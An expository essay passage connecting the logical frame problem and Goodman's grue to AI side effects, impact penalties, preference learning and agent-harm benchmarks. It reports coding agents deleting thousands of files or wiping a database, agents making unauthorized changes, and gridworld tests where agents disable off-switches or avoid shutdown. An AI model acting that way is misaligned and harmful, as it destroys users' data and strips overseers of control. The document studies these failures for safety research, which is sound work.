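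Suppose we add 9,000 fluents to the earlier 1,000, and define them all so that they change whenever one particular action occurs. That action now changes 9,005 of the 10,000 fluents, or about 90%, although its effect on the world is the same as before. Adding fluents about distant stars would lower the percentage. So "most" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a list of properties.

Logic can describe fridgeons briefly:

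fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x) ∧ on(Fridge, s)

We then apply the inertia default to *on* and let *fridgeon* follow from it. Even if we treated *fridgeon* as a fluent in its own right, one successor state axiom would be enough:

fridgeon(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = switch-on ∧ particle(x)) ∨ (fridgeon(x, s) ∧ a ≠ switch-off)

The variable x covers every particle, so the axiom is no longer than one for a single lamp. Fridgeons therefore do not make the logical frame problem harder.

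Fodor himself was criticizing the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which a program updates only the facts that change. He argued that a program with facts about fridgeons in its database would have to update indefinitely many of them. He thought that preventing this would require a rule for excluding "kooky" concepts, which would in turn require a formal account of how common sense divides up the world.

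Lormand proposed a simpler remedy in a chapter of *Epistemology and Cognition* (1991), a collection edited by the philosopher James Fetzer. The program keeps the definition of "fridgeon" in a dictionary, separate from its database. To find out whether Nancy, a neutron, is a fridgeon, it looks up the definition, checks that Nancy is a particle and that the fridge is on, draws the conclusion in temporary memory, and then erases the conclusion. If someone tells the program that Nancy is a fridgeon, it stores those two facts instead. When someone switches the fridge off, the program then changes one database entry. Modern planners treat derived predicates in much the same way.

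This deals with how much work updating takes. It doesn't restore the original justification for assuming that most things stay the same, because we still have no reason to count the fridge turning on as one change rather than a change in every particle.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar difficulty about induction in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman called a thing *grue* if it is examined before some future date T and is green, or if it is not examined before T and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so by the same inference we should expect all emeralds to be grue, which means that those not examined before T are blue.

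Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the language we start with. He was replying to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions one. Let *bleen* be the reverse of grue, so that a bleen thing is blue if someone examines it before T and green if nobody does. People who grew up with these two words would need to mention a date to define "green", which they would define as "grue if examined before T, and otherwise bleen".

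We can compare this with the inertia default by making "grue" a fluent that is true of a thing if it is before noon and the thing is green, or if it is noon or later and the thing is blue. Suppose an emerald sits untouched on a table, and at 11:59 it is both green and grue. If we apply the default to *green*, the emerald is still green at 12:01 and is no longer grue. If we apply it to *grue*, the emerald is still grue and has therefore turned blue. If we apply it to both, default logic gives one extension for each outcome, and circumscription also allows both, as it did in the Yale shooting problem, so neither logic gives *green* priority over *grue*.

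The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Fodor made "much the same point" about inertia as Goodman did about induction. In both cases, a general principle has no definite consequences until someone chooses the predicates. But unlike "grue", which leads to a false prediction about the emerald, "fridgeon" leads to no false prediction. If every particle is a fridgeon now, predicting that they will all be fridgeons in a minute is exactly as safe as predicting that the fridge will still be on. Lormand points out that "fridgeon" is even ideal for induction, because if one particle is a fridgeon, the fridge is on, and so every other particle is a fridgeon too.

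Grue is a more serious problem than fridgeons for anyone trying to justify inertia, because it undermines the default itself. Fridgeons affect only the count of changes, and so undermine only the argument that the default is reliable because most things persist.

Less exotic fluents can also cause errors of this kind, as "not tails" did in McCain's coin example. John Pollock, in *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, found that "either … or" properties also disrupt a different default, that we may believe our eyes. This default should fail for people in rose-colored glasses, since things that look red to them often are not. Nearly everyone who either wears such glasses or was born in the first second of the twentieth century is someone who wears the glasses, so red appearances are unreliable in this group as a whole. A person born in that second belongs to the group, so he would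 have to distrust his eyes merely because of when he was born.

Pollock blocks the inference by allowing only properties that are "projectible", Goodman's term for those we may use in induction. He admits that no theory of projectibility is generally accepted, and that the word names a problem more than it solves it.

### Which properties deserve to count

One might answer that some properties belong to the nature of things and others are by-products of our definitions. When Fodor switches on his fridge, a particle in another galaxy becomes a fridgeon, but nothing happens to the particle itself. Philosophers call this a "Cambridge change". In the stock example, Xanthippe becomes a widow at the moment Socrates dies, wherever she is. Counting only real properties, or only the natural kinds that science discovers, would exclude fridgeons and presumably grue. But it would also exclude many fluents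 that common sense needs, such as who owns a house, which can change without anyone going near it, or whether Xanthippe is a widow, which a lawyer needs to know. We would also need an account of what makes a property real.

Causation seems more promising. Seager states the default in causal terms, saying that things generally stay the same "unless directly acted upon". Switching on a fridge does not act on distant particles, so they don't count as changing when they become fridgeons. This also gives a reason for persistence, since an undisturbed thing has no cause to change. But some things change without being disturbed. An atom of polonium-218 has an even chance of decaying in any 3.05 minutes, whatever happens around it, so an atom intact now has only about one chance in 1,000 of being intact in half an hour. Causation doesn't settle the case of the emerald either. Nothing acts on the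 emerald at noon, so people who think in terms of grue will expect it to stay grue. To correct them, we would already have to know that turning blue needs a cause and staying green doesn't.

Lormand argues that a program's database should contain only basic concepts, plus abbreviations for combinations it uses often, such as "my Bulgarian grandmother". A program that constantly needed facts about individual fridgeons would have to store and update them. This explains why nobody bothers with fridgeons, and it doesn't require a theory of what is real. But until noon, *green* and *grue* apply to the same things, so their past usefulness cannot distinguish them. "Basic" is also relative to a language, since someone who had "fridgeon" as a basic word could define "Fodor's fridge is on" as "there are fridgeons". Lormand replies that every system that reasons about the world has to learn which basic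 facts to infer from which others, whether or not it uses the sleeping dog strategy. This is a fair defense of the strategy, but it still relies on a theory of learning to justify inertia.

Hayes treated the choice of vocabulary as part of the work of formalizing a domain. In the late 1970s he tried to write down "naive physics", the everyday understanding of the physical world, and much of the work on liquids went into deciding what to count as an object. A river stays the same river while the water in it changes, but a cup of water that someone pours on the floor is the same water in a new place. The author has to decide which of these to track before persistence can come out right. On this view there is no need for a rule that excludes fridgeons, because they are not in the vocabulary unless someone puts them there. This describes well what competent authors do. It doesn't explain why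 some vocabularies work better than others, and it offers little to a program that has to form its own concepts. (People who design an impact penalty face the same choice when they select the features it measures.)

We can give a more modest justification if we drop the claim about most properties and judge each fluent by its past record. Telephone numbers usually last for years, parked cars stay put for hours, and a cat may stay in one place for a few minutes. A program can assume by default that each of these stays the same for a suitable period. This does not require counting all properties, so fridgeons are not a problem. But inferring future behavior from past records is induction, so Goodman's problem still applies.

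### Fetzer and Hayes on induction

Fetzer thought that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction. His paper *The Frame Problem: Artificial Intelligence Meets David Hume* appeared in a journal in 1990 and in a book the next year, both times with a commentary by Hayes. Hume had asked what entitles us to draw conclusions about the future from the past, and doubted that anything does. According to Fetzer, the problem of induction is to justify some inferences about the future as opposed to others, and the frame problem is to do the same.

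The encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem* (Fetzer, 2005) draws on Bertrand Russell's remark that it is false that the future will be like the past in every respect, and trivial that it will be like the past in some respect. We need to know which respects, and Fetzer looks for them in the laws of nature. If every Ferrari in history happened to be red, "all Ferraris are red" would be true but not a law, because someone could have repainted one. "Gold is malleable" is a law because no process can take malleability away from gold, whereas a price of $500 an ounce is only a temporary attribute.

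Fetzer holds that a law must mention every factor that affects the outcome. For example, a match of a certain composition lights if someone strikes it while it is dry, there is oxygen, and every other relevant condition is met. A system is *closed* if our description of it is complete in this sense. Fetzer concludes that the frame problem can be solved in principle for closed systems with finitely many relevant properties. This leaves out cases like McCarthy and Hayes's telephone call, in which we can always think of another factor, and people wanted the inertia default for such cases.

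According to Fetzer, Hayes answered that the problem is to find good ways to express these inferences, not to justify them. Hayes also observed that events usually turn out as common sense expects. Fetzer replied that a habit can work well even if we have not justified it. He noted that even Hayes thought a solution would require a theory of causation.

Someone who knew for certain what every action does would face no problem of induction, but would still have 99,500 non-effects to write down in the earlier example. Lormand similarly argues that frame axioms were a bad idea because there were too many of them, however reliable they were. The Yale shooting problem is further evidence that representing non-effects is a separate problem from induction. Nobody asked for proof that guns stay loaded while people wait, and everyone agreed that the axioms should entail Fred's death. The difficulty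 was finding axioms that did, and an answer to Hume would not have supplied them. Conversely, a successor state axiom expresses the non-effects on a fluent in one line, but gives no evidence that its list of causes is complete.

Hayes was therefore right about the frame problem as he and McCarthy had posed it, which was how to state what an action does not change. Fetzer was also right that anyone who acts on the inertia default needs reasons to believe its conclusions, and a formalism cannot provide them.

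The argument continued in the online journal *Psycoloquy*, where contributors offered more accounts of what the frame problem was. Harnad (1993) recounts in *Problems, Problems* that Jaap van Brakel called it a special case of the problem of describing the world completely, while Hayes and Kenneth Ford regarded many of the problems under discussion as distinct. Harnad traced the frame problem to the question of how a program's symbols come to be about anything.

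One exchange between Fetzer and Hayes was only about how to write laws. Fetzer suggested using *cond*, Lisp's "if … then" instruction. Hayes objected that a program can use *cond* to reason from a condition to its outcome, but not from the absence of the outcome to the absence of the condition. Fetzer answered that prediction requires only the forward step. The murder mystery requires the backward step, since we infer that the gun was loaded because Fred would otherwise have survived. So people who accept the same law on the same evidence may still have to work out how to write it down.

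## Side effects and what a goal leaves unsaid

An agent with a complete and accurate account of what its actions change could still do a lot of damage. A goal, like an effect axiom, covers only a few of the things an action might change. Someone who asks a robot to move a box across a room will probably not mention the vase in its path, the walls or the cat. A *side effect* is a change an agent causes that is not part of its goal and that people would object to.

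Omitting a fluent from a goal is only partly like the frame problem. If the description of an action omits a fluent, we can't predict whether the action changes it. When the omission is in the goal, we may be able to predict the change but still can't tell whether anyone minds it, so even an agent that predicts perfectly can break the vase.

### The vase in numbers

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step it takes. It can go straight across the room in four steps, knocking over the vase, or go around the vase in six:

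- Straight across: 10 − 4 = 6
- Around the vase: 10 − 6 = 4

With a successor state axiom for *broken*, the robot can prove that the vase will break on the first route and stay intact on the second. The robot still goes straight across, because the reward does not depend on the vase. If we subtract 5 for a broken vase, the straight route is worth only 1 and the robot goes around. Subtracting 1 would not be enough, since the straight route would still be worth 5. The deduction has to be more than 2, the amount the extra steps take off the reward.

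Now suppose we keep the deduction of 5, but the robot's description of moving omits that the robot knocks over whatever is in its way. The robot concludes by the inertia default that the vase will survive. It expects a reward of 6, goes straight across and breaks the vase. This time the robot fails because its prediction is wrong, even though its preferences are right. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys side effects that arise because an agent's model ignores part of its environment, and describes some incompleteness as inevitable in any complex setting.

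Omitting a vase from a reward function has a more definite effect than omitting a frame axiom about it, which only leaves open whether the vase stays intact. Without a term for the vase, the reward gives it a weight of zero, so a broken vase counts as just as good as an intact one, even if nobody decided that.

Preferences and frame axioms also differ in how many must be written down. The earlier example with 1,000 fluents needed 99,500 frame axioms. Preferences concern outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about, so one weight per fluent, or 1,000 in total, might be enough. But this works only if people's preferences about one fluent don't depend on the others. Someone with a cat may not mind an open door inside the house as long as the front door is shut. With 1,000 true-or-false fluents, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations that people could in principle have preferences about.

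### Indifference and extreme values

The box and the vase come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper mainly about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The paper points out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" about the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. We could penalize breaking the vase, but the agent might disturb many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls, and listing them all may not be feasible. The designer wants something closer to "do the task, subject to common-sense constraints".

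Amodei and colleagues remark in a footnote that this "seems related to the frame problem" and cite McCarthy and Hayes. They correctly describe the frame problem as an obstacle to specifying things efficiently, but don't explain the relation. Their classification of failures shows where the two problems differ. They put side effects among the failures that come from a wrong objective, which can lead to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, and separate these from failures caused by insufficient training data or an inadequate model.

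*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) develops the comparison through program verification, where people have to specify the many quantities that a program should not change. This is a closer parallel than the situation calculus. In the earlier example of the deposit procedure that wiped out every other balance, the specification left out something its author wanted, just as the robot's reward did. Nobody was trying to predict what the procedure would do.

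Programmers can rule out unwanted side effects with a modifies clause, which bans changes to anything it doesn't list. A robot can't obey such a ban, because it can't cross a room without moving air and wearing down the floor, so someone has to decide which changes matter.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the stronger claim, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some variables will often set the others "to extreme values". For example, suppose a delivery robot's reward depends only on speed, and driving faster makes more noise. The robot will drive at top speed and make as much noise as it can by driving, even though its reward doesn't depend on noise.

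The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this is not obviously true. The claim is likely to hold when the agent maximizes something and so pushes it to unusual values, but perhaps not when the agent only has to reach an ordinary value. Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, argues that extremes are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to avoid extremes that might interfere with its own goal, but not extremes that would harm only other people, as with the noise. Russell's claim is therefore most plausible for variables that the agent can trade for more of what it wants. If a variable is unrelated to the objective, the agent has no reason to push it in either direction.

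### Telling a planner what to leave alone

Two decades earlier, Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had tried to build such constraints into a planner. In one of their examples, someone tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up to tape.

"The First Law of Robotics" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed two kinds of constraint on plans. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb*(C) if everything that satisfies condition C at the start still satisfies it after every action. *Restore*(C) requires this only at the end of the plan, so an agent may open a closed drawer if it later closes the drawer. When a constraint conflicts with the goal, the goal takes priority over *restore* but not over *dont-disturb*.

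For the documents, the constraint is:

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The variable f covers everything, so nothing may go from satisfying this condition to violating it. Deleting paper.tex makes isa(paper.tex, file) false, which violates the constraint if there is no copy on tape. Before adding the deletion to its plan, the planner considers four responses:

- **Disavow:** Accept the action if the harmful effect was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex exists.
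- **Confront:** If the effect occurs only under some condition, make sure that condition is false. This fails because deletion always removes the file.
- **Evade:** Satisfy the constraint in another way, here by copying the file to tape first.
- **Refuse:** Reject the action and look for another way to free space.

The agent has to avoid only new violations. If a constraint protects private files and one of them is already public, the agent doesn't have to hide it. The agent can therefore satisfy any set of dont-disturb constraints together, at worst by doing nothing.

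For restore constraints, the planner first finds a way to reach its goal and then adds steps to clean up. For example, it can uncompress old mail files, search them for a message and compress them again. This can fail if the planner uses an irreversible action in the first stage when a reversible one would also have worked. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they examined, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

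Their analysis showed that checking an action for possible harm takes polynomial time, so the check remains manageable as descriptions get longer. But they assumed that the agent knows everything about the initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that each action's description is accurate and lists every effect, including indirect ones. If the description of deleting a file omitted the loss of the file, the planner would find no violation. People also have to think of each constraint themselves, because the method doesn't work out the preferences that a goal leaves unsaid.

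### Asking which features may change

An agent could instead ask about what its user forgot to mention. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide the features of the environment into those the agent may change, those it may not, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The agent treats the unknown features as forbidden until the user answers. This is like the inertia default, but applied to preferences, because the agent assumes that a change is unwelcome unless it has reason to think otherwise.

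Asking about everything would burden the user, so the agent first works out which answers could affect its plan. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and perhaps moving a box. The robot doesn't ask about a second box and a second door, because its best plan would leave them alone whatever the user said.

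If the agent can ask only one question, about a limited number of features, it chooses the one with the smallest *maximum regret*, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked a better question of the same size. Suppose the route known to be safe takes ten steps, crossing the carpet takes four, and moving a box takes eight. The agent can ask about either the carpet or the box:

- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden but the box was allowed. It takes ten steps when it could have taken eight, so its regret is 2.
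- If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is forbidden but the carpet was allowed. It takes ten steps when it could have taken four, so its regret is 6.

It therefore asks about the carpet.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 small grids, each with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question as good as the best one found by exhaustive search, and found it faster. A simpler method that added useful groups of features one at a time did well on very short questions but fell behind on somewhat longer ones. In the worst case, though, the number of plans to compute doubles with each additional relevant feature. The agent also needs a complete model of the environment, because it cannot ask about side effects it does not foresee, such as letting the cat out by opening a door.

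The 2018 method is meant to improve on a safe plan that the agent already has. A 2020 follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers an agent that doesn't start with a safe plan. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

### Learning from what people have already arranged

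Shah and colleagues noticed that a house contains information about its owner's preferences. If Alice has been walking around a room for weeks and the vase in the middle is intact, she has probably been avoiding it. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 50% chance of breaking it on each walk. The chance of it surviving five walks would be only 1 in 32, so an intact vase is good evidence that Alice cares about it. The robot can learn much less from the state of a carpet if it looks the same whether or not she likes walking on it.

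Their algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, makes this reasoning precise. Let θ be a set of weights for features such as "number of broken vases", and s₀ the state in which the robot starts. The probability of s₀ is the sum over all the histories that could have led to it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

The algorithm looks for the weights that make s₀ most probable. It assumes that Alice usually chooses the better action when the difference is large but acts almost at random when it is small. The robot then adds the weights it has inferred to a multiple of those in its instructions:

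θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

Shah and colleagues tried this in small simulated worlds. The robot avoided a vase and a toy train that its instructions did not mention. In another world it had no instructions, but it saw apples in a basket and harvested more. It also put a battery in the train to keep it running, a useful change that a penalty on all changes would discourage.

The method failed when Alice's route went nowhere near the vase. She would have left the vase intact whether she cared about it or not, so the robot inferred almost no preference and broke it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and it avoided breaking it. The algorithm also needs to know how the world works, and in these tests the researchers chose the features by hand. Even then, it infers only preferences that people's actions have helped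 to satisfy. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which we want but did not put there.

The inferred preferences can also conflict with Alice's instructions, since the preferences mostly favor leaving the room as it is and the instructions usually require changing it. The choice of λ determines how much weight each gets. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot might do better to ask Alice about such conflicts.

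### Unrequested changes by AI agents

Today's coding and office agents are mostly language models, which have learned a lot about what people usually want. Someone who asks for a tidier folder rarely has to explain that family photos are valuable, but these agents still make changes that nobody requested.

In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, links that make one folder appear inside another, so that a program deleting through one can remove files elsewhere. This looks like a failure of prediction, which a stronger preference for keeping the files would not have prevented alone.

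*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes an April 2026 case in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. The agent later apologized, but the apology is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can recognize damage afterward whether or not it predicted it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reported incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Of these, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. These are shares of reported cases, so they don't measure how often agents cause such harm. The paper concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to the file system.

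Benchmarks can measure how often agents make unwanted changes if they check for those changes as well as for success. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a goal and a separate list of the changes the user has authorized. For example, a request to reply to a customer's email about an outage does not authorize a comment on the related internal ticket. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask before changing anything.

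Eleven models from late 2025 and early 2026 made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on the rest. Across models, it ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. These figures are for breaches of permission, including some that a user might not mind.

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that agents complete while causing harm. A model slightly altered an ordinary coding task and wrote a test for a particular kind of damage. If an agent completed the task and caused the damage, the task became a candidate, and the researchers kept the 150 candidates that other models rated best. In one, the user wants a script that adds the contents of file2.txt to file1.txt and doesn't add them again if it runs again. The agent's script empties file2.txt after copying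 its contents. Faulty prediction is unlikely to explain this damage, since emptying the file is how the script avoids adding the text twice. The user hadn't mentioned wanting to keep the original.

Strong models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of these tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the damage in question. Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which earlier agents had caused that damage, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports much lower rates for routine work. When asked only for information, one agent made unrequested changes in 9 of 465 cases and another in 2 of 466. According to the paper, side effects are likely to matter more in systems where one change triggers others.

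Newer models seem to do better. Tenten, a developer site, reports that unintended behavior on OpenAI's internal computer-use test fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

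## Penalties on impact compared with inertia defaults

A designer who cannot list every vase could instead charge the agent for disturbing things in general. Amodei and colleagues proposed this in 2016. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, since the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want. They also thought that one method might serve many tasks, because knocking over furniture is a bad idea in most of them. With such an *impact penalty*, the agent's reward becomes:

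task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The designer has to choose a *baseline* to compare the current state with, a *deviation measure* d for how far the two states differ, and a *weight* λ for how heavily to penalize the difference.

Because the penalty is weighed against the task reward, the agent can still make changes that its task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid breaking the eggs. With a suitable weight, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a couple of steps does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

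### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues compare baselines using the example of a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off.

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. The vase was intact then, so the agent has no reason to let it break. But this baseline also penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. Suppose the belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer, and the agent only has to cross the room. If the customer eats the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

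The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized for the difference at every step while the vase is safe. If the penalty is 1 per step and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase on the floor brings a total penalty of 15. Putting it back on the belt, where it breaks three steps later, brings a total of only 3. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

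*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing keeps the vase safe, so the agent is not penalized for leaving it there.

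A direct comparison at each step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized. In both methods, the agent therefore simulates what would happen if it did nothing further, once from the state after its action and once from the baseline, and compares the results.

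Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a case that the stepwise inaction baseline still gets wrong. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The ordinary inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home.

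Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an earlier effect, and none of the three baselines reliably encourages one without the other. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a proposal from the 2020 paper to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent in every state where the task is complete. They object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Many tasks are also never definitely complete, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down.

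### Measuring the difference

One simple measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many other states the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it cannot. (In a discounted version, R gets smaller as the journey gets longer.) If s is the current state, b the baseline state and S the set of all states, the measure is:

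d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0), summing over every state y in S

This is the average loss of reachability. Gains do not count.

A room where the robot is on the left or the right and a vase is intact or broken has four possible states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all four. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only two, so the penalty for breaking it is half the weight. In the earlier example, the straight route through the vase was worth 6 and the way around it was worth 4. If the robot incurs the penalty once, any weight above 4 makes it go around.

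Adding a second vase brings the number of states to eight. Breaking one vase leaves four of them reachable, for a penalty of ½, and breaking both leaves two, for a penalty of ¾. The penalty is therefore higher for breaking two vases than for breaking one, but each further vase adds only half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds less than a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, which would again require finding out what people value.

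*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total that the agent could expect to earn from the i-th of these if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as it could. With ∅ for doing nothing, the definitions are:

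- Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
- Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)
- AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase and to reach the window, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing now. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the second at 10. The penalty before scaling is 10 and the scale is 20, so the scaled penalty is half the weight, as it was under relative reachability.

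Turner and colleagues argue that different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and the goal the designer should have specified may be one of them. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals is therefore likely to preserve its ability to pursue the right one after a correction.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that is switched off. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it does not discourage disabling the switch. However, penalizing gains can also discourage useful improvements.

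### Results in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained an agent by trial and error in three of them, using eight weights for each penalty and keeping the best. A score of 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one. One world, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), had a box in the agent's way. If the agent took the short route, it pushed the box into a corner, where it stayed permanently. The agent scored 0 without a penalty, and penalizing only the loss of the baseline state did not help. With either relative reachability or the AUP measure, it scored close to 1.

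In the other two worlds, the agent mostly did fine without a penalty, scoring 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase on the belt. These worlds therefore mainly tested whether a penalty does harm. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline lowered the sushi score to 0, and its discounted version with the inaction baseline lowered the vase score to 0. Both measures did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

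*Conservative Agency* used five gridworlds to test whether an agent would push a box into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. An AUP agent with a perfect model of its world behaved well in all five, an agent with relative reachability in three, and an agent without a penalty in two. But that version of relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test with their baseline and with gains included, so the results are better evidence about those two choices than about using goals instead of states.

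An AUP agent without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared actions only one step ahead. If it did nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it immediately seemed to gain only one step of activity. In the paper's example, with its usual discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. However, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect with the box.

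### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, where every square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a living square dies unless two or three of its neighbors are alive. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way. The agent earns points by building patterns in marked places or by removing red ones. Green patterns earn it nothing, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them.

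Wainwright and Eckersley tried penalizing agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. Some levels contain *spawners*, which keep producing new patterns at random. The penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners, much as the starting-state baseline gave the gridworld agent a reason to take the sushi. When the penalty had a large weight, agents tended to do nothing.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network produced after random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

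| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | higher | 28% of those without it |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% of that without it | 39% |
| Remove red patterns | about the same | about 75% |

Penalizing every changed cell prevented more side effects than AUP on some tasks without spawners, but the agent earned less reward. Near the spawners, it usually earned none. AUP gives only a small penalty for changes that are easy to reverse, such as moving a crate, so its agent was freer to pursue the task.

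Some of the results were also puzzling. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one or two, although more had helped in the gridworlds. At the highest weights, the agent stopped moving entirely. For these comparisons, Turner and colleagues tested agents on their training levels, so the figures in the table do not measure how well the method would work on new levels.

### Powerful agents and sensitive worlds

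Before either measure existed, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered what would make a penalty safe for an AI far more capable than people. Their baseline is a world in which nobody succeeded in turning the AI on. They would describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If X is the event that the AI comes on, and V is a combination of values for all these quantities, one version of the penalty is the largest value, over every V, of:

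|P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The idea is that an AI could not take over the world without noticeably changing some of these probabilities. Using probabilities also avoids penalizing effects that nobody could have foreseen. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and votes for the candidate who wins by a single vote. The effect is large, but the AI did not make that candidate's victory predictably more likely.

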